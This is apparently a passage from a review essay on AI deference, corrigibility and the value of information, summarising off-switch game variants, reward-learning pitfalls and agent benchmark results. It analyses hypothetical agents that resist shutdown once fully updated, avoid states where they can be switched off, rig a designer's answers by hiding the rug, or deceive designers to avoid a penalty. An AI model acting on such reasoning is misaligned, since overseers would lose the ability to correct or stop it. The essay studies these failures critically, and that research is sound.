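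Wängberg and colleagues say their analysis covers any way in which the human's decisions might depend on U, but the five-number formula can give the wrong value if her error rate depends on how much is at stake. Suppose a harmful crossing is worth either −1 or −19, with equal probability, so the average is still −10. The designer always lets the first kind through, always stops the second, and never stops a harmless crossing. She is wrong about half of the harmful crossings, so the five-number formula values waiting at 6 − 4 × 0.5 = 4. Waiting is actually worth 6 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 1 = 5.8, because she makes mistakes only when little is at stake. The general condition above gives the right figure.

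### Noisy choices and options that cannot be compared

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, find it odd to model a fallible human as someone who sometimes minimises her own utility. They also note that the robot in that model never learns her preferences. In their version, the human first sends the robot a message containing her choices between pairs of options, such as risottos with different amounts of butter. The robot uses them to infer a probability distribution over her utility function, then considers a new option and either adopts it, keeps the status quo or defers to her. Her choices are noisy, much as in the logistic model.

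The main conclusions of the original game still hold. Deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and a robot defers to a fallible one only if it is uncertain about her utility. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the utility function never deferred. Robots that kept a distribution over utility functions sometimes deferred, and the accuracy of their approximation made little difference. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid learning methods that provide no measure of uncertainty. They treat every failure to defer as disabling the off switch, but a robot that crosses a rug without asking may still have a working switch.

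They also consider what happens if communication itself lowers utility. A robot that is certain of the human's utility never defers in that case, even to a rational human, because deferring gains it nothing. An uncertain robot has to weigh the loss from communicating against the gain from deferring. If consulting our designer takes up one point's worth of her time, the robot should stop deferring at e = 0.3 instead of 0.4.

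Sometimes the designer can't rank the options. In one of Benavoli and colleagues' models, she can't tell two options apart if their values differ by less than some limit. Deferring then has two possible payoffs, one for each option, both reduced by a small penalty for her indecision. Suppose a crossing is worth 2 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2, the limit is 3, and the penalty is 0.1. Crossing at once is worth −0.4 and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers, the designer stops the harmful crossing but can't choose between the beneficial one and switching off, so deferring is worth either 0.8 × 1.9 = 1.52 or 0.8 × (−0.1) = −0.08. The robot defers if it goes by the higher figure and switches itself off if it goes by the lower one.

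In another model, the designer has several utility functions. She might care about both speed and the rug but have no rate at which she would trade one for the other. The robot can then rule out an option only if another one dominates it, and nothing dominates deferring to a rational human when the robot is uncertain. This result is weak because nothing may dominate acting immediately either. Benavoli and colleagues expect robots to defer more often in such cases, since several utility functions are harder to learn than one, but they do not prove it.

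### When the agent knows something the designer doesn't

So far the designer has known everything relevant that the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, an agent helps a designer delete some files. Her operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The agent's code for the job is equally likely to be legacy code written for 1.0 or modern code written for 2.0, and only the agent knows which. These are the payoffs if the code runs; otherwise the payoff is 0.

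| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the agent always asks before it runs the code. On version 1.0, running unknown code is worth −1 on average, so the designer refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so she agrees. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The agent can do better by running legacy code immediately and asking only about modern code, which raises the expected payoff to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 7/4. No other pair of policies does as well, so the agent runs legacy code without asking, even though the designer is perfectly rational and they both want the same thing.

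When the agent has legacy code, it does better not to defer, because the designer would refuse the code on version 1.0, where it works, and allow it on version 2.0, where it fails. Deferring would be worth −0.5 on average, while running the code at once is worth 1. If the agent could tell her which type of code it had, she would allow only code that matched her system. The expected payoff would rise to 2, and the agent could always defer. More generally, Garber and colleagues prove that an agent can always defer to a designer who knows everything it knows, even if neither of them knows the full situation. An agent that knows everything the designer knows never needs to defer.

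An agent does not always defer more as the designer becomes better informed. A second example has three versions of the operating system and two types of code, all equally likely.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

In this example, the agent defers less when the designer has better information. If she can see only the first digit of the version number, the agent does best to ask every time. She agrees only on version 2.0, and the expected payoff is 1. If she can see the whole number, she could also allow type B on version 1.1, where it works, and refuse it on 1.0, where it does a lot of damage, but only if she knows the code is type B. The agent therefore does best to run type A without asking and ask only about type B, so that she can infer the type from being asked. The expected payoff rises to 4/3, compared with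 7/6 if the agent still asked every time.

Garber and colleagues prove that more information never lowers the expected payoff if the agent and the designer follow the best pair of policies. This extends the rule about free information to two decision makers. But more information can make the agent defer either more or less. Giving the agent less information can make it defer less, and so can letting it send more messages. In one family of examples, adding a single message changes the agent from always deferring to almost never deferring.

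Similar results hold if the designer draws no conclusions from whether the agent asks. In that case, giving her more information can even lower the expected payoff, so an agent may do better by keeping her less informed. This is more worrying than the file-deletion example, where the agent acts without asking because that serves her better. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice. They also note that a payoff function may not capture everything she wants, so she could have reasons to prefer more deference than would maximize the expected payoff.

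### Fully updated deference

The off-switch game ends after one decision. An agent that operates for longer can learn from each correction, and eventually it may have nothing left to learn. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, argues that this undermines the approach of using uncertainty about the objective to make an agent defer.

In its example, an agent considers three utility functions equally likely, and no outcome does well under all three. The agent starts to pursue the first and sees its programmers reaching for the off switch. It concludes that the first was wrong and that the other two are now equally likely. Suppose the best compromise between these two is worth 4 under either. If the agent shuts down, the programmers can achieve 6 on their own, because they know which one is right. Shutting down seems better than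 compromising, so the agent should let them switch it off.

But the agent could also avoid being switched off, learn from the programmers which utility function is right, and pursue that one without leaving them in control. This might be worth 10, because the agent is more capable than the programmers. If it expects to learn the right function with probability q and otherwise to compromise, which is worth 4, this option is worth 4 + 6q. That is more than the 6 from shutting down if q is above one-third.

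Once the agent has learned all it expects to learn, no decision by the designer can change its mind. It then gains nothing by deferring, and any chance that the designer will make a mistake gives it a reason not to defer. Like Cohen's agent that expects no further information, it maximises the average of the objectives it still considers possible. An agent that can foresee this may resist shutdown from the start.

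Arbital considers whether we could avoid the problem by making the agent believe that it can't learn the true utility function by observation. This belief would remove the agent's reason to defer. The agent defers because it thinks people's actions depend on the true utility function, and if they do, it can learn the function by watching them.

None of this harms the designer if the agent learns her true objective, because it would then overrule her only when she was making a mistake. If it learns a different objective, it would resist correction just like an agent with a fixed wrong objective, and it would also resist attempts to change its prior. Arbital's entry argues that this is the likely result for any prior that people currently know how to write down.

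### Replies to the objection

The Astral Codex Ten blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes a short exchange on the subject. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch game paper, defends the approach against Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised the objection.

Russell replies that an agent could become certain of a very bad objective only if its prior gave the true objective zero probability. An agent with a broad prior would learn gradually, and would act cautiously and ask permission in the meantime. He adds that staying on to observe is itself an action that people might object to, for example if the agent is blocking a railway line. The agent should therefore announce that it plans to stay on and wait for a decision, as it would with any other action. If staying on is guaranteed to be harmless,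 he sees no problem with it.

Yudkowsky answers that the agent can stop learning while it is still uncertain, and will do so when the expected loss from gathering more information exceeds the expected benefit. He expects the average of the remaining objectives to be so far from what people want that maximising it would destroy everything they value. If someone did find a rule for reliably learning human values, he says, an agent that used it could safely act on its own, but it still wouldn't let anyone switch it off.

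Russell's point about staying on is good, but it also depends on the agent's prior. In Arbital's example, staying on is better than shutting down under every utility function the agent considers possible, provided it learns well enough. If the programmers still try to switch it off, the agent can only conclude that they are making a mistake. An agent with a broader prior could conclude that staying on does harm under the true utility function, which would give it a reason to shut down.

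Russell also argues that a small error in the prior might not matter much. If the agent ends up with an objective that is only 0.1 per cent different from the true one, he says, people would still get at least 99.9 per cent of the value they could have had. Something close to this is true if the two objectives never differ by more than 0.1 per cent of the whole range of values, because the agent can then lose at most 0.2 per cent of that range. But the loss can be much larger if the objectives differ by 0.1 per cent only on average. In Cross and colleagues' example, the proxy was wrong about just one setting of the switches, and the trains still crashed.

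Astral Codex Ten concludes that the disagreement depends on whether the agent could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. This seems right, because the value of information gives an agent a reason to defer only about errors it considers possible, but an off switch is most useful for errors nobody anticipated.

### When the prior or the reward model is wrong

Carey (2017) works through an error of this kind in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot tries to maximise a human's reward without knowing exactly what it is. In Carey's example, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ and a safe one is worth 1. The human knows whether θ is 0 or 1, and the robot considers both equally likely. The robot has the correct formula with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1, a programmer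 has made a sign error and the robot uses 2 + 52θ instead.

The faulty robot calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both values are higher than the safe action's, so the robot sees no value in learning θ and treats an order to do anything else as a human mistake. In the 5 per cent of cases where θ is 1 and the formula is wrong, the human loses 50 points. This lowers her expected score by 2.5 points, to −1.05 at best. An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey.

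She does better if the programmers hard-code the robot to shut down on command. She can order the safe action and then shut the robot down if it starts on the risky one. This is worth 1 if the formula is right and 0 if it is wrong, which averages to 0.9. But it works only if the robot has to pass through a state where she can shut it down. If the faulty robot can avoid that state, it will, because it calculates that going there could only lose it reward.

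Carey also tries rewarding the robot for shutting down. If the reward is large, the robot shuts down even when nothing is wrong, and the human gets nothing. If the reward exactly matches what the robot would otherwise expect, a tiny gain from avoiding the button is enough to make the robot avoid it, and a tiny loss is enough to make it accept shutdown.

The theorem about deferring to a rational human doesn't apply here because it assumes that the robot's beliefs about the reward are correct. Carey points out that a wrong prior would cause the same failure. The example shows that the robot's incentive to defer can disappear when the human most needs to stop it. It doesn't show how often such errors would occur, because it was built to have a disastrous outcome. Carey would prefer shutdown to depend on something easier to get right, such as one small module that engineers can verify.

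### Obedience that doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs

Researchers call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists people's attempts to correct it or switch it off. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, state three conditions under which an agent that accepts shutdown is sure to benefit the human on average. The agent must always shut down when she tells it to. It must ensure that she is vigilant, meaning that she orders a shutdown whenever she should expect, given what she knows, that this would be better than letting the agent continue. It must also be cautious, meaning that shutting it down at any point would not leave her worse off than a neutral level of 0.

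The proof has two cases. If continuing would be worse than shutting down, the human orders the agent to shut down and it obeys. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. The agent therefore does at least as well as if it always shut down, which is worth at least 0.

None of these conditions requires the agent to have the right prior or to see any value in the human's decision. An obedient agent can therefore miss points that a well-informed agent would have gained. A designer still counts as vigilant if she stops every harmful crossing and nine out of ten harmless ones, but our robot would get only 0.6 points by obeying her, compared with 2 by crossing at once. Carey and Everitt also acknowledge that the human has to supervise the agent constantly, which may be impractical.

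*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) tries to build obedience into what the agent maximises. It argues that no single reward function can meet five standard conditions for corrigibility in every environment of a certain class, in which the agent can tamper with its own rewards or shut down. It therefore proposes several reward functions in strict order of priority. The agent considers its task only after satisfying the safety ones, so no amount of task reward can justify ignoring a shutdown order, and deference would no longer depend on the value of information.

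### Steering the answer

An agent that learns its objective from people may also be able to influence what they say. Suppose our robot always concludes that the rug doesn't matter if the designer lets it cross, and that the rug matters if she stops it. It could close the door before asking so that she can't see the rug. Closing the door takes one point's worth of time, but she then always says yes. The robot scores itself by the objective it ends up with, so it expects 10 − 1 = 9 points from closing the door and only 6 from asking honestly.

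The designer does worse if the robot closes the door, whatever she wants. If she doesn't mind about the rug, she gets 9 points instead of 10, and if she does, she gets −11 instead of 0. The robot values her permission at 10 − 2 = 8 points, before subtracting the point for closing the door. Real information about a fixed objective can't be worth more than full information, but the robot's figure is twice that value because it has chosen an objective that is easy to satisfy.

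*Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that rule out this behaviour. Let ρ(R | h) be the probability that the agent's learning rule assigns to the reward function R after a history h. The rule is unriggable if the expected value of ρ(R | h), calculated in advance, is the same for every policy the agent could follow. Our robot's rule fails this test because the expected probability that the rug doesn't matter is 0.6 if the robot asks honestly and 1 if it closes the door.

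A rule is uninfluenceable if learning the reward function amounts to learning facts about the environment:

ρ(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

The sum is over the possible environments μ. The agent's actions can affect how much it learns about μ, but not which reward function goes with each μ. Every uninfluenceable rule is unriggable, because an agent that updates by Bayes' rule can't expect its probabilities to move in a particular direction. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues show that the converse holds if the set of possible environments is rich enough.

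Keeping the average probability fixed is not enough to protect the designer. Suppose the robot can't close the door, but its learning rule also lets it draw lots instead of asking her. With probability 0.6, the draw leads it to conclude that the rug does not matter. The average probability is the same as when it asks, but the result of the draw does not depend on what she wants.

| | What the robot expects by its own rule | What the designer can expect |
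|---|---|---|
| Asks honestly | 6 | 6 |
| Closes the door first | 9 | 1 |
| Draws lots | 6 | 1.2 |

If asking took up any of the designer's time, the robot would draw lots instead. We can detect the problem by applying the test separately to each environment. If the designer cares about the rug, asking leads the robot to assign a probability of 0 to the rug not mattering, while drawing lots leads it to assign 0.6 on average.

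A robot with an uninfluenceable rule would ask honestly. It would realise that the designer always says yes when the door is closed, so it would learn nothing from her permission then, or from drawing lots. But it still needs a correct response model. If the door were already closed and the robot wrongly assumed that she could see the rug, it would take her permission as proof that she didn't mind. It would expect 6 points from deferring to her, though she could expect only 2.

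## When more information about the goal does not help

The proof that free information never lowers an agent's expected score assumes that the agent interprets every answer correctly and makes the best possible use of what it learns, that answering takes no effort, and that the designer knows what she wants. If one of these assumptions fails, information about the goal can be useless or harmful.

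### Agents that cannot make full use of the true objective

Suppose the designer cares only that her robot reaches the far side of a hall, ten moves away, and the robot can plan only three moves ahead. If she tells it her true objective, no plan it can consider earns any reward, so all its moves look equally good and it wanders about. She would do better to reward every move towards the far side, even though she doesn't value those moves in themselves.

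Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this idea into the optimal reward problem, which separates the reward that guides an agent from the standard by which we judge it. For a given agent and a given range of environments, the optimal reward function is the r̂ that maximises

E[ F(history of the agent when r̂ guides it) ]

Here F scores everything the agent does in its lifetime. Singh and colleagues had evolutionary fitness in mind, but F can also be the return under a designer's true objective. If her true reward function is among the candidates for r̂, the optimal candidate serves her at least as well as her true reward does. An ideal agent given her true reward would already do as well as possible under it, so a different reward would not improve its score.

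In one simulation by Singh and colleagues, an agent lived in a grid with food in one corner and water in another. F was the number of steps on which the agent was not hungry, but the agent couldn't eat while thirsty. They tried 3,240 reward functions. Every one that beat the best reward based on hunger alone also penalised thirst, and only a narrow range of penalties worked well.

In one experiment in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010), a simulated bird searches three dead-end corridors for worms. There is one worm at a time, and whenever the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of one of the other corridors. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird can see a worm only from the same square, and it doesn't keep track of where it has already looked.

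| What guides the bird | Worms eaten per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| The designer's own reward | 0.09 |
| Nothing (random moves) | 60 |
| The best reward found | 745 |
| The designer's own reward, in a bird that tracks where it has looked | 1,153 |

The limited bird ate fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps on average when it was given the designer's own reward. The best reward weighted eating at 0.147 and doing something the bird had not recently done from the same square at 0.989, which kept the bird searching.

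Another experiment let the bird see the worm but limited how far ahead it could plan. When the bird could plan eight or more moves ahead, the designer's own reward was the best. When it couldn't plan at all, it moved at random whatever the reward. Between these limits, a better reward than the designer's sometimes helped as much as two extra moves of planning.

The true objective still has value in these results. Sorg and colleagues found the best reward by simulating many candidates and counting the worms, which they could do only because they knew what the designer wanted. They used that knowledge to choose the bird's reward instead of giving it to the bird directly. Their method also requires a good simulation of the environment, although a reward tuned in one environment can work in another. In a test with a strong wind, the bird averaged 0.078 worms per step with a reward tuned elsewhere,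 0.081 with a reward tuned for that test, and 0.034 with the designer's own reward. A method in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) adjusts the reward while the agent is running.

### Lessons the agent misreads

An agent that plans well can still end up worse off by learning if its response model is wrong. Suppose the robot watches the designer cross the room on a day when she has plenty of time. If she minds about the rug, she walks around it. If she doesn't mind, she is equally likely to take either path when she is just crossing the room, but she always walks over the rug when she wants to teach the robot that this is fine.

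Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, use a similar example with a lawn. They call a person literal if she simply pursues her objective and pedagogic if she acts so as to teach it. (A literal person in this sense has nothing to do with a literal agent.)

If the designer walks over the rug, the robot knows that it can take the short path. If she walks around it, a robot that assumes she is just crossing puts the probability that the rug does not matter at 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. A truthful answer would then be worth 1.7 points, so if asking takes up 1 point, the robot asks. A robot that assumes she is teaching is certain that the rug matters, and takes the long path without asking. These are the expected scores:

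| | Robot assumes she is just crossing | Robot assumes she is teaching |
|---|---|---|
| She is just crossing | 7.7 | 7.2 |
| She is teaching | 8.0 | 8.4 |

A robot that had not watched her would ask at once and expect 8.4 − 1 = 7.4. The robot that wrongly assumes she is teaching gets only 7.2, so it would have done better not to watch.

Milli and Dragan prove that the four scores always come in this order when the person and the robot share the same payoff. If the person teaches, a robot that expects teaching has the best response to her, so it does at least as well as one that expects a literal person (8.4 against 8.0). If the robot expects a literal person, teaching helps it at least as much as acting literally would (8.0 against 7.7). If the person acts literally, a robot that expects this has the best response, so it does at least as well as one that expects teaching (7.7 against 7.2).

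The paper concludes that it may be safer to assume the person is literal. But its proof compares scores with two different people, and part of the gap between 8.0 and 7.2 exists because a teaching person is more helpful, so the proof doesn't show which wrong assumption loses more. In the table, wrongly assuming a literal person loses 0.4 points and wrongly assuming a teaching one loses 0.5. If asking took up 1.5 points, the losses would be 0.6 and 0.15, and assuming a literal person would be the worse mistake.

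The data support their advice better. Their demonstrations came from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through grids with three colours of tile, each either safe or dangerous. Some participants earned points only for their own moves, while others also earned the points scored by a learner who would see their demonstration. Even when people were trying to teach, the robot that assumed teaching identified the right reward function slightly less often than the robot that assumed literal behaviour, though the difference was not statistically significant.

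One reason may be that people don't all teach as the model predicts. The teaching model described only 70 per cent of the people in the teaching group better than the alternative did. In simulations with this mixture, the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching fell by about ten points, to 90 per cent, but it was still more accurate than the other robot. People must therefore differ from the model in other ways too.

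Improving the robot's predictions of human behaviour may not help either. Milli and Dragan show that a model can predict behaviour better and still be worse for inferring objectives. It may be more accurate for behaviour that already reveals the objective, but predict poorly in the ambiguous cases where the robot needs it most.

### Means mistaken for ends

An agent can also misread an answer by confusing what the designer wants for its own sake with what she wants as a means to something else. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025), Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her assistant should cook more vegetables if she likes the taste, but look for healthier ice cream if she dislikes the taste and chose vegetables for her health.

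Developers often learn reward functions by asking people to choose between short clips of behaviour. The usual response model assumes that a choice depends only on the rewards within each clip. Marklund and colleagues assume that people also consider what is likely to follow:

P(choose clip A) = σ( rewards in A + V(end of A) − rewards in B − V(end of B) )

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function. V(s) is the total future reward above the long-run average that the designer can expect from state s under the best policy.

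If each clip shows a single step and both clips start in the same state, the reward at the start cancels out and her choice depends only on V at the two end states. The usual method instead attributes her choice to the rewards at those states. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and enough comparisons to link all the states, the learned reward function equals V plus a constant, so more answers bring the agent closer to the wrong function.

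This can produce the worst possible result in the example from Van Roy's lecture notes, where the agent must cross a stepping stone worth −1 to reach a goal worth M and then wait a long time. The stepping stone has a high V because the goal comes next, so an agent that treats V as the reward stays there forever. With a 1 per cent chance of leaving the waiting state at each step, this happens for any M above about 1.01.

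A much smaller confusion can have the same effect. Suppose the learned reward is (1 − w)·r + w·V, where r is the true reward. With M = 100 and the same 1 per cent chance, the agent stays on the stepping stone once w exceeds about 0.02. The designer then gets −1 per step when she could have got 0.97.

The theorems about severe misalignment cover only this three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever an agent can visit high-reward states only rarely but can easily stay in the unrewarding states that lead to them. They cite an agent that learned to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from a reward model. It climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed at the top, because the model rewarded it for being there.

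The designer's choices can still be informative if the agent interprets them correctly. An agent that has learned V and knows how its environment works can recover the true reward, up to a constant, by subtracting the expected V of the next state under the best action from the V of the current state. This works only if the designer correctly judged where each state leads.

Rewarding the means to a goal helped the limited robot in the hall but ruins the result for a capable planner on the stepping stone. A designer can avoid this problem by rewarding progress with a term of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the kind that EPIC removes before comparing reward functions. The agent loses the bonus if it moves back, so it can't collect the bonus repeatedly, and the best policy stays the same.

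### When the designer pays little attention

Answering takes effort, and a busy designer may not look closely at what the robot shows her. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this with a variable for attention. Let Δ be how much better one option is for her than another, by her own judgement after full deliberation. The log-odds that she picks it are

log-odds = η + β·Δ

Here β measures how much she attends to this comparison, and η covers habits and superficial preferences, such as a liking for confident answers. If β is close to zero, she chooses almost at random even when Δ is large.

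An even split of answers can mean that the options are almost equally good, or that the difference is large but hard to notice. The usual model treats both cases as a small difference. This mistake matters most for outputs that look fine but contain a subtle problem.

To find the value of an answer in the rug example, suppose the robot asks which path the designer prefers. The noise level is 4 points, as before, when she pays full attention, and she has no habits or superficial preferences (η = 0).

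| Attention | Correct if the rug does not matter | Correct if it matters | Value of the answer | Actual gain if the robot assumes full attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 73% | 98% | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| Half | 62% | 88% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Quarter | 56% | 73% | 0 | −0.37 |

When the person answering gives the robot's question a quarter of her full attention, the robot should ignore her answer and take the long path. If the robot assumes she is fully attentive, it follows her answer and does worse than if it had never asked.

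Asking more questions is an inefficient way to make up for low attention. When attention is low, the information in each answer is roughly proportional to the square of attention, so halving attention leaves about a quarter of the information. Suppose two plans differ by δ points and the agent wants to know which is better, with a probability of error of at most α. Xing proves that the agent needs at least 4(1 − 2α)² / (βδ)² independent answers, where β is the attention of the person answering. If that person picks the better plan 60 per cent of the time and α = 0.05, this minimum is 20 answers. A majority vote would need nearly 70.

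If an evaluator pays more attention to some comparisons than to others, even unlimited answers can lead to the wrong ranking. In Xing's example, plans A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0, and the evaluator pays most attention when comparing B with C. She favours the better plan in every pair, but for some small ε, the log-odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C. The usual method gives each plan one score, chosen to fit all three comparisons as closely as possible. The scores are about 2.7ε for A, 3.3ε for B and zero for C, so B ranks first. B's score is too high because the evaluator noticed its advantage over C so clearly.

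A more flexible model can't fix this by learning from the same answers. Xing proves that many combinations of rewards, attention and habits would produce exactly the same choices. The agent needs other evidence, and response times may provide some. In an earlier experiment, 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. The time taken to choose carried 0.035 bits about how much closer it was. The participants were judging angles rather than expressing preferences, so response times may be less useful when people evaluate an agent's plans.

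The evidence from preference data is weaker. If one set of scores explained people's choices between language models, the log-odds around any loop of comparisons would sum to zero. In 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers, 4.2 per cent of the log-odds could not be explained by any set of scores, compared with 2.5 per cent expected from chance. The excess was statistically significant, but it shrank when Xing counted ties as half-wins. Xing acknowledges that it could also come from combining votes by different people on different prompts.

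An agent's questions should make the important difference between the options easy to see. If the robot tells the designer that the short path runs over her rug, it may learn more from one answer than from dozens of her choices between videos of the two paths. But it shouldn't draw her attention only to the rug, because then she might forget that she is in a hurry.

### When there may be no settled objective

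Asking even an attentive designer for more information about the goal doesn't help if she hasn't decided what she wants. Stuart Armstrong objects to methods that assume people already know their true reward function. He thinks people have clear preferences only within partial models of familiar situations, and that a single objective for everything has to be constructed from those preferences.

In one example, a person tells an AI that her real goal is money, and confirms it when the AI asks if she is sure. If the AI assumes she knows her real goal, it has no reason to ask more and becomes a money-maximiser. If it treats her answer as a simplification, it will test cases where money is separated from the things that usually come with it. It might ask how she would feel about being rich but unable to buy anything, and despised by everyone.

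The rug example shows how this changes the value of a second question. Suppose the designer has said she doesn't mind the robot driving over the rug, but today its wheels are muddy. A robot that takes her answer as final assigns no value to asking again. A robot that assigns a probability of 0.3 that she will change her mind once she considers the mud would take the long path if it couldn't ask, and values a truthful answer at 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 points.

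This calculation still assumes that she would reach a definite view about muddy wheels if asked. Marklund and colleagues go further with their idea of specification uncertainty, assuming that enough thought would settle her whole objective. Armstrong's objection is more serious if her conclusion depends on how she thinks the question through. She might forgive the mud if she thought about her hurry first, but object to it if she thought about the cleaning first.

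We could then choose a procedure for working out her preferences, such as showing her a fixed set of scenarios and combining her answers by a fixed rule. If we treat the result as her true objective, the value of information is the expected gain from learning it before acting. All the earlier formulas still apply, but this value depends on the procedure. Suppose one reasonable procedure has a 0.8 probability of finding that the rug does not matter, and another has a 0.4 probability. Learning the result would be worth 3.2 points under the first and 1.6 under the second. If asking takes up less than 1.6 points, the robot should ask under either procedure.

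The agent also must not be able to steer the procedure. If the order of the questions affects the result, the agent might choose the order that gives it an easy objective, much like the robot that closed the door before asking for permission. Someone other than the agent, such as the designer, should fix the order in advance.

Some conflicts may remain under any acceptable procedure. More questions can't resolve them, so the agent should look for actions that do well on both sides of the conflict. Rolling up the rug and putting it back is worth 9 whether or not the designer cares about the rug. With that option, the robot loses at most 1 point by never finding out what she wants, which is a small loss if asking can't settle the question.

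### Agents that do not know their purpose

*Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose* (Garcia, 2024) proposes an agent that avoids information about its own stated objective. This "oblivious agent" can use a hidden utility function to score possible states, but it can't inspect or change the function. Once it decides to pursue a state, it forgets that state's score, and it can't delete anything else from its memory. Its full utility is the hidden score minus a penalty for what it knows about the hidden function.

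Garcia argues that this would lead the agent to do what its designers want. If it did something they disliked, they would correct it, and the correction would reveal something about the hidden function. To avoid the penalty, the agent would try to work out what they wanted and do that. Garcia claims that this works even if the hidden function is unrelated to the designers' wishes, and that it works better as agents become more intelligent.

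The argument does not adequately connect corrections to the hidden function. If that function is unrelated to what the designers want, the agent learns from a correction about their wishes but not about the function, so there may be no penalty to avoid. The agent also needs to know the true objective as much as any other agent does, because it has to predict what will provoke a correction.

The penalty also gives the agent a reason to hide its mistakes. Suppose misbehaving is worth 10 on the hidden function and behaving well is worth 6. If the agent has a 0.99 probability of deceiving its designers, the penalty must exceed 4 / 0.01 = 400 to make honesty the better choice. At 0.9999, the penalty must exceed 40,000. Garcia points out that a large enough penalty always exists unless the agent is certain to succeed. But a more intelligent agent would probably be better at deception, so designers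 would have to keep raising the penalty. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the method improves with intelligence.

Garcia reports no experiments and says it is unclear whether the design could work with language models. Garcia also warns that the agent might try to change what its designers want instead of doing it. An agent would usually do better if it could ask its designers what they want, but an oblivious agent has a reason not to ask, because the answer might reveal its purpose.

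## What missing information costs language-model agents

We can calculate the value of an answer about the rug because the robot has a table of payoffs. A language-model agent, in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with software tools, usually has no such table. Researchers therefore measure the value of information for these agents by experiment. They remove part of a complete task description and measure how much worse the agent does. Then they let the agent ask for the missing information and measure how much of the loss it recovers.

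### What the experiment measures

The loss and the recovery do not exactly measure the value of information. The loss is the difference between how well an informed agent and an uninformed one do, so it grows if the uninformed agent handles the missing information badly. When the designer leaves out the rug, a literal robot scores 6.4 points less on average than an informed one, although full information is worth only 2.4 points to a robot that plans well.

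The recovery depends on whether the agent asks, whether it asks about the right thing and what it does with the reply. Suppose the robot plans well but asks in only half of its runs, and a fifth of its questions are about the wrong thing. It then recovers 0.5 × 0.8 × 2.4 = 0.96 points. A literal robot that asked by default and accepted the reply would recover 6.4.

The experiment also has only one true objective per task, the one in the original description, so it doesn't average over a prior over objectives. Averaging over many tasks makes up for this only if the researchers remove the kind of information that real designers leave out.

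### Removing part of a task description

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment in *LHAW* on tasks from three existing benchmarks. TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software company, SWE-Bench Pro asks agents to repair real software, and MCP-Atlas tests whether agents can choose and use external tools. Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that agents could get at least halfway through with the full description, so that later failures would point to the missing information rather than a lack of skill.

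A language model divided each description into pieces and sorted them into goals, constraints, inputs and context. Goals specify what to produce. Constraints are rules, thresholds and methods, such as which customers count as "top" customers. Inputs are the files, data and systems to use, and context is background knowledge, such as the meaning of a firm's jargon. The model also rated how much damage a wrong guess about each piece would do (its criticality) and how easily an agent could guess it (its guessability), each as 0, 0.5 or 1. Pieces that scored high on criticality × (1 − guessability) got priority for removal. This score is a crude stand-in for the value of information, and it is zero for a piece that makes no difference or that the agent can work out.

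A piece of information can be deleted from a task's instructions or replaced with a vague phrase. One task asks for a spreadsheet with sky-blue header cells and horizontally centred values. After deletion, the instructions tell the agent to change the header colour and make sure all values "are in their cells", which is odd enough to suggest that something is missing. The vague version asks for "a specific shade of blue". In tests of both methods on TheAgentCompany tasks, an agent succeeded at least once in three attempts on 29.6 per cent of the variants with deletions and 19.2 per cent of those with vague phrases. Pu and colleagues suggest that vague phrases lead agents to make confident but wrong assumptions. In their main tests, they delete one or two pieces of information.

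They then ran agents on each shortened description, or variant, and classified it by the results. A variant is outcome-critical if every attempt fails, divergent if some attempts succeed but they end differently, and benign if the agent reliably fills the gap. They discarded variants that had become different but valid tasks, as when "users aged 18 to 34" became "all users". The final set has 285 variants. Because they chose the mix, and made half of the MCP-Atlas variants outcome-critical, the average loss doesn't measure the effect of a typical omission.

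In the last condition, the agent could question a simulated user, a language model that had the original description. The simulated user answered questions about the missing pieces and otherwise told the agent to use its judgement. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved at least once in three runs.

| Benchmark and model | Full description | Part removed | Part removed, agent may ask |
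|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 47 | 78 |
| MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42 | 74 |
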